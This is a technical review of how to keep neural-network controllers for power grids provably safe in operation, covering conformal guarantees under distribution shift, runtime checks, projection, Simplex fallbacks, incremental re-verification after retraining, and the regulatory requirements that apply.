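The evidence on distribution shift comes mainly from forecasting. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work on European day-ahead prices in which a feedback method related to adaptive conformal inference raised coverage from about 74% to the 80% target. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases from similar conditions. Its coverage stayed near 80% at every hour of the day, while the baseline methods missed the target by a wide margin in the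 early morning and evening. Demand may be harder to handle. According to *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026), it combines seasonal shifts, abrupt weather changes and varying volatility, whereas most methods address one kind of shift.

Some published coverage figures have no guarantee. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI* (2026) describes a Bayesian network for AC-OPF on grids of up to 500 buses, with about 95–99% of values falling within two predicted standard deviations. These bands depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, as does the extended stability region in the inverter study. *A Unified Mamba--MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026) applies adaptive conformal intervals to inverter transients, but calibrates them on overlapping time windows, so it reports its coverage as empirical.

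Calibrating separately for each topology would protect against grid changes, but real archives may not have enough data. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,393 grid states from seven months at the Slovenian transmission operator. These states included 1,785 combinations of line statuses, 1,049 of which occurred only once. A 90% conformal interval needs at least nine calibration cases, and only 53 combinations had ten or more states. With the archive frozen at a given date, at most 2.84% of later states matched a topology in it. All the lines that changed status were in neighbouring countries, so a less strict definition of a match might leave more usable data.

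### Comparing the guarantees

| Guarantee | What it promises | Over what | Shift it tolerates | What an operator could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case certificate | No violation | Every input in the operating set, for the modelled grid | Any input shift inside the set | Whether inputs are in the set and the topology matches |
| Random testing without violations | A low violation rate | New cases from the test distribution | None; the rate can rise by the total variation distance | Results on recent cases |
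| Wasserstein bound | Average loss rises by at most $L\rho$ | All distributions within distance $\rho$ | Input shifts up to $\rho$, within the region where $L$ holds | $L$ with a verifier; $\rho$ only roughly |
| Ordinary conformal | Error within $q$ with probability $1-\alpha$ | Average over exchangeable cases | None; coverage can fall by the total variation distance | Coverage on recent outcomes |
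| Reweighted for a known shift | The same probability after the shift | Average over the new inputs | Input shifts with known weights | Effective sample size; weights for a few inputs |
| Weighted towards recent cases | The same probability, minus a weighted distance | Average over new cases | Slow drift, or a change some time ago | Recent coverage and time since the last known change |
| Adaptive conformal | Miss rate close to $\alpha$ | Long-run average over time | Any, including grid changes | Running count of misses |

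Rare failures are difficult for every method that relies on samples. A conformal margin that allows one miss in 10,000 cases needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, or almost 14 months of hourly data. The grid's topology is likely to change many times in that period, and cases from before and after a change may not be exchangeable.

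## Keeping a certificate valid in operation

The control system has to check the proof's assumptions before it acts on each output of the neural network, because the proof does not show when they have stopped holding. The system also needs another way to run the grid when a check fails.

### Checks before each action

For a dispatch network on the 118-bus grid, the input check compares each of 198 values with a lower and an upper limit. The topology check compares the reported status of 186 lines and 54 generators with the list that the proof covers. Both checks together take well under a millisecond. The software should also compare a hash of the stored weights with that of the verified network. For a feedback controller, the software checks whether $V(x)\le\rho$, which takes about as much computation as running another small neural network.

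Limits can change too, because a line can carry less power on a hot day. If the operator stores the proved margin as well as the verdict, some of these changes need no new proof. On the two-bus grid, the proof shows that the line never carries more than 0.75 pu. The certificate remains valid if the rating falls from 0.8 to 0.77 pu, but not if it falls to 0.72 pu.

The checks are only as reliable as the data they use. The US–Canada task force on the August 2003 blackout found that the regional coordinator's state estimator, the program that reconstructs the grid's condition from measurements, failed to produce reliable results for much of that afternoon. It had the wrong status for lines that were out of service, so a topology check based on the same data would have passed.

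A line can also trip a second after a check has passed, and the dispatch then stays in force until the next check. Only a proof that includes the outage covers that period. The surrounding software can introduce errors too. If an update starts sending loads in megawatts to a neural network that takes per-unit inputs, the check will catch the mistake only if it reads the same numbers that enter the network.

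### Why a detector of unusual inputs is not enough

A statistical detector flags inputs that look unlike past data, so it can flag an input that the proof covers and miss one that the proof does not cover.

A detector of unusual inputs can accept an input that the certificate does not cover and raise an alarm for one that it does. Suppose the certificate covers 60% to 100% of nominal for each of 99 loads, and past loads were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A common detector measures each load's deviation from the mean in standard deviations, adds up the squares, and raises an alarm if the sum is above 123, which 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. If one load is at 101% and the rest are typical, the sum is about 110, so the detector accepts the input even though it is outside the operating set. If half the loads are at 60%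 and the others at 100%, the sum is 1,100, so the detector raises an alarm even though the certificate holds.

A detector is still useful for warning that the network's average cost or a conformal margin may no longer match past results.

### Fallback and projection for dispatch

When a check fails for a dispatch network, a conventional solver can take over. A lighter safeguard is projection, which replaces the predicted dispatch $\hat p$ by the nearest one that meets the limits:

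$$\min_p\ \lVert p-\hat p\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i=\sum_i d_i,\quad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\quad |F(p-d)|\le f^{\max}.$$

The matrix $F$ gives the DC line flows that result from the power balance at each bus. Unlike clamping one generator, projection also determines which other generators make up the difference. On the two-bus grid with a load of 1.2 pu, projection changes a prediction of 0.85 pu for the cheap generator and 0.35 pu for the expensive one to 0.80 pu and 0.40 pu.

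In tests by Liu and colleagues, DC projection removed essentially all violations on grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses. The full calculation took 1.0, 4.5 and 11.3 milliseconds, compared with less than half a millisecond for the same network without projection. On the 300-bus grid, projection raised the average cost gap from 0.02% to 0.56%.

Projection also kept violations low on the heavily loaded grid, because the program used the new limits and the new matrix $F$. With the old data, it would have enforced the old limits. But updating a matrix is much quicker than repeating a proof, and the result satisfies the DC limits whatever the neural network predicts. Projection doesn't guarantee that the AC flows are within their limits.

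For AC dispatch, the corresponding safeguard is the solver correction that took longer than solving the problem without a neural network. The correction is meant to call the solver only when a power-flow calculation on the network's prediction finds a violation, but every test case triggered the solver. If a certificate's proof covered the actual flows, inputs inside the operating set would not need the solver.

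The solver can also fail. On the 300-bus grid, it found no solution for 108 of 1,000 ordinary test cases, so an operator needs another option, such as keeping the previous dispatch for one more interval and using reserve generation to cover the change in load.

### When a controller can hand over safely

A fallback for a feedback controller takes over a system that is already moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which a primary controller runs the system, a monitor checks for imminent safety violations, and a backup controller takes over in time to prevent them. In one system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

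The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the state reaches its limit. If a grid with inertia $M=8$ seconds loses 0.1 pu of generation, its frequency falls at 0.625 hertz per second. If the fallback needs 0.2 seconds to replace the missing power, the frequency drops another 0.125 hertz in that time, so the monitor has to switch at or above 49.325 hertz to keep the frequency above 49.2 hertz. With an inertia of 4 seconds, it has to switch at or above 49.45 hertz. The switching rule therefore depends on the grid model, just as a certificate does.

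*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for switching to the fallback. A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor must switch if the learned controller's next action could lead to an unsafe state within one control period, or to an unrecoverable state at the end of it. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor follows this rule, every switch happens while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

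To find recoverable states, the researchers use a barrier function $B(x)$. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the fallback can never bring it from positive to negative. The monitor switches when

$$\hat B(x,u)-\lambda(u)\le0\quad\text{or}\quad x\notin A_r(u).$$

$\hat B(x,u)$ is a Taylor estimate of $B$ one control period ahead if the controller takes action $u$, and $\lambda(u)$ bounds the estimate's error. $A_r(u)$ contains the states from which no variable can leave its permitted range within the period.

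In a test of the method on a simulated microgrid, a neural network had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of 480 volts, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback. The monitor was tested by replacing the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. It switched to the droop controller after 127.4 control steps on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. At 3.2 milliseconds per step, the average margin was about 9 milliseconds.

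The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than one control step. The monitor ran inside the simulator and checked each command against the current state, so a late command could reduce performance but couldn't bypass the check.

The study describes its design as provably correct, but the argument has two gaps. The formula estimates $B$ only at the end of a control period, so it doesn't rule out a brief violation in between. The researchers also computed $\lambda$ with a general-purpose optimiser that may stop at a local maximum. If the resulting value is too small, the monitor may switch too late.

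In a Simplex architecture, safety depends on the fallback and the monitor, so engineers can retrain the neural network without a new proof. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network after a failure and then return control to it, whereas in the traditional design the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. Damare and colleagues return control when $B$ is large enough to stay positive for several steps at its current rate of change, which prevents rapid switching.

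A change in the grid can still invalidate the fallback's proof. Damare and colleagues derived a separate barrier function for each of three microgrid configurations. When they disconnected the diesel generator during a run, the neural network kept the voltage on target. However, a barrier function derived for the old configuration doesn't prove that the fallback could have recovered in the new one.

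Some good fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance proof, and demonstrates this on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. On a grid, such a check would have to finish within the control period, which is much easier for dispatch than for an inverter.

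### How much time a grid allows

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's transmission grids. PJM (2026), a large US grid operator, reports that NERC issued its highest-level alert after large customers such as data centres abruptly cut their load or caused strong oscillations. These events take seconds, which leaves little or no time to respond while they are happening.

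For events this fast, the fallback must be automatic and already running. Sending a suspicious command to a human operator, as in Georgia Tech's design, is practical only for slower decisions such as dispatch, which typically runs every five minutes in North American power markets. That leaves ample time for a solver that needs a second or two.

### Renewing a proof after retraining

Retraining the neural network voids the old proof, and a firmware update can too if it changes the precision of the weights or the timing of the controller. New inverter firmware can alter the grid model even if the neural network is unchanged.

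A small change to the weights doesn't always require a new search. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove this for changes to the last layer. If the old proof established a margin of at least $\underline h$, the same proof structure works for the new network as long as the weight change $E$ satisfies

$$\lVert E\rVert_F\ \le\ \frac{\underline h}{\lVert c\rVert_2\,r}.$$

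Here $\lVert E\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, $c$ contains the coefficients of the outputs in the property, and $r$ is the greatest possible length of the last layer's input vector.

The last layer of the two-bus network combines $\max(0,d)$ and $\max(0,\,d-0.75)$ with weights 1 and −1. At a load of 1.2 pu, these inputs are 1.2 and 0.45, so their Euclidean norm is $r=1.28$. With a margin of 0.05 pu, the proof holds for weight changes with a norm of up to $0.05/1.28=0.039$. If retraining moves the first weight to 1.03, the line carries at most 0.786 pu, which is still below its limit of 0.8 pu. If the weight moves to 1.05, the flow reaches 0.81 pu, which exceeds the limit, so the property is false.

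*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to prepare for retraining by giving each weight a range in the original proof. Any later network whose weights stay within those ranges is already certified. In the two-bus example, both final weights could vary by 0.03. Wider ranges allow more retraining but loosen the bounds. The paper also notes that if only the last layer changes, a verifier can start from the stored bounds on the layer before it.

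For larger changes, IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses the search tree from the old proof. The tree's final cases still cover every input, whatever the new weights are, so IVAN recomputes the bounds for those cases and splits further only where necessary. It also removes splits that helped little in the old proof and favours ReLUs whose splits helped a lot. In the best case, this reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

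The next table shows the overall speed-up after the researchers stored the weights as 16-bit or 8-bit integers, as engineers often do to run networks on small devices. The first five networks classify images, and those in the last group advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

| Network | Neurons | Speed-up, 16-bit | Speed-up, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
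| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The speed-up was smaller for 8-bit weights, which differ more from the originals. The comparison used older verifiers running on a CPU. α,β-CROWN processes many cases in parallel on a GPU, so reusing a tree might save it less time.

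The method might also help after a line outage, because line constants are fixed weights in the part of the computation that represents the grid, and the old cases still cover the whole operating set. But an outage changes some of these constants completely rather than slightly, and Ugare and colleagues did not test any grid models.

### Reusing proofs for the same network

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save combinations of ReLU states that a verifier has ruled out and reuse them in later queries about the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The reuse is sound only if the new query's input set and set of forbidden outputs are each the same as the earlier query's or smaller.

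That condition excludes most changes an operator worries about. A wider load range enlarges the input set, and a lower line rating enlarges the set of forbidden outputs. If the load range shrinks, the old certificate already covers it. The method is more useful for computing the original certificate. In a binary search for the worst-case violation, combinations ruled out before a timeout at 1 pu remain ruled out when the verifier tests 1.5 pu.

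An operator could also prove the controller safe on a small box around each new load forecast instead of on one large set. Many of these proofs would be similar. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut based on templates, which are regions of values at an intermediate layer that a verifier has already proved safe. If the bounds for a new box fall inside a template, the proof can stop at that layer.

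If a network has $L$ layers, the template is at layer $k$, and a fraction $\rho_k$ of new boxes match, the speed-up is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+\text{overhead}-\rho_k\,(L-k)/L}.$$

For a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2, a 60% match rate and 5% overhead, verification is 1.6 times as fast. With no matches, it is 5% slower. In experiments on image classifiers, results ranged from a 1.91-fold speed-up to a 14% slowdown. Templates worked poorly when different boxes left different ReLUs undecided, because a template wide enough to cover them all was too loose to prove.

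### Verification time and dispatch intervals

A voltage network for the 118-bus grid has 412 quantities to check: active and reactive output for 54 generators, 118 voltages and 186 line currents. At the 100 seconds that Giraud and colleagues allowed for each search, checking them all on one machine takes more than 11 hours. Only three searches fit in a five-minute dispatch interval. A fourfold speed-up would reduce the total to just under three hours. Finishing within one interval would take about 140 machines, or 35 with the speed-up.

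Operators therefore have to renew most certificates before they need them. They can keep the old neural network in service until the verifier has finished with the new one. Stiasny and colleagues suggest using verification results to decide where to collect more data for retraining. Operators plan maintenance outages, so a verifier can prepare certificates for the resulting topologies beforehand. After an unplanned outage, the system can look for a stored certificate and use the conventional solver if there is none. The Slovenian records contain many one-off topologies, which suggests that there will often be no stored certificate.

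### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III of the 2024 text includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for it to function. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands fits this description well, and a dispatch network fits it less well. However, the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so the dispatch network's status is open to argument.

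These requirements don't apply until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the technical requirements.

The 2024 text of those sections neither requires nor mentions formal proof. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. A certificate could serve as evidence of robustness, and a Simplex architecture fits the reference to backup plans. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, so a company that expects to retrain its network has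 good reason to describe the planned retraining in the first assessment.

In North America, recent action on AI and the grid has focused on data centres as electricity customers. On 16 July, the US federal energy regulator, FERC, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which gives NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit standards for computational loads. The order doesn't address neural networks that control the grid.

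NERC's operating standards generally state what operators must achieve and let them choose the software. TOP-001, for example, requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after an outage. The assessment must consider line and generator outages and equipment ratings, the same data needed to check a certificate's grid model. The standard doesn't require formal proof, and operators must still do the assessment if their controller has a certificate.

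Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment whose failure could injure people, are more open to formal methods. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lists formal proof as a verification technique and recommends it more strongly at higher safety levels, but the standard was written for conventional software. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, doesn't consider neural networks for safety functions.

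They also name three newer documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk AI: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI. None is specific to power grids.

The three documents also recommend a procedure for writing the property. A safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into a measurable limit, and a specialist in formal methods translates that limit into a form a verifier can process. For a grid, "no line may overheat" might become a limit on current and then an inequality over a set of loads. Each translation can introduce an error that no verifier will detect, so all three people need to review the final inequality.
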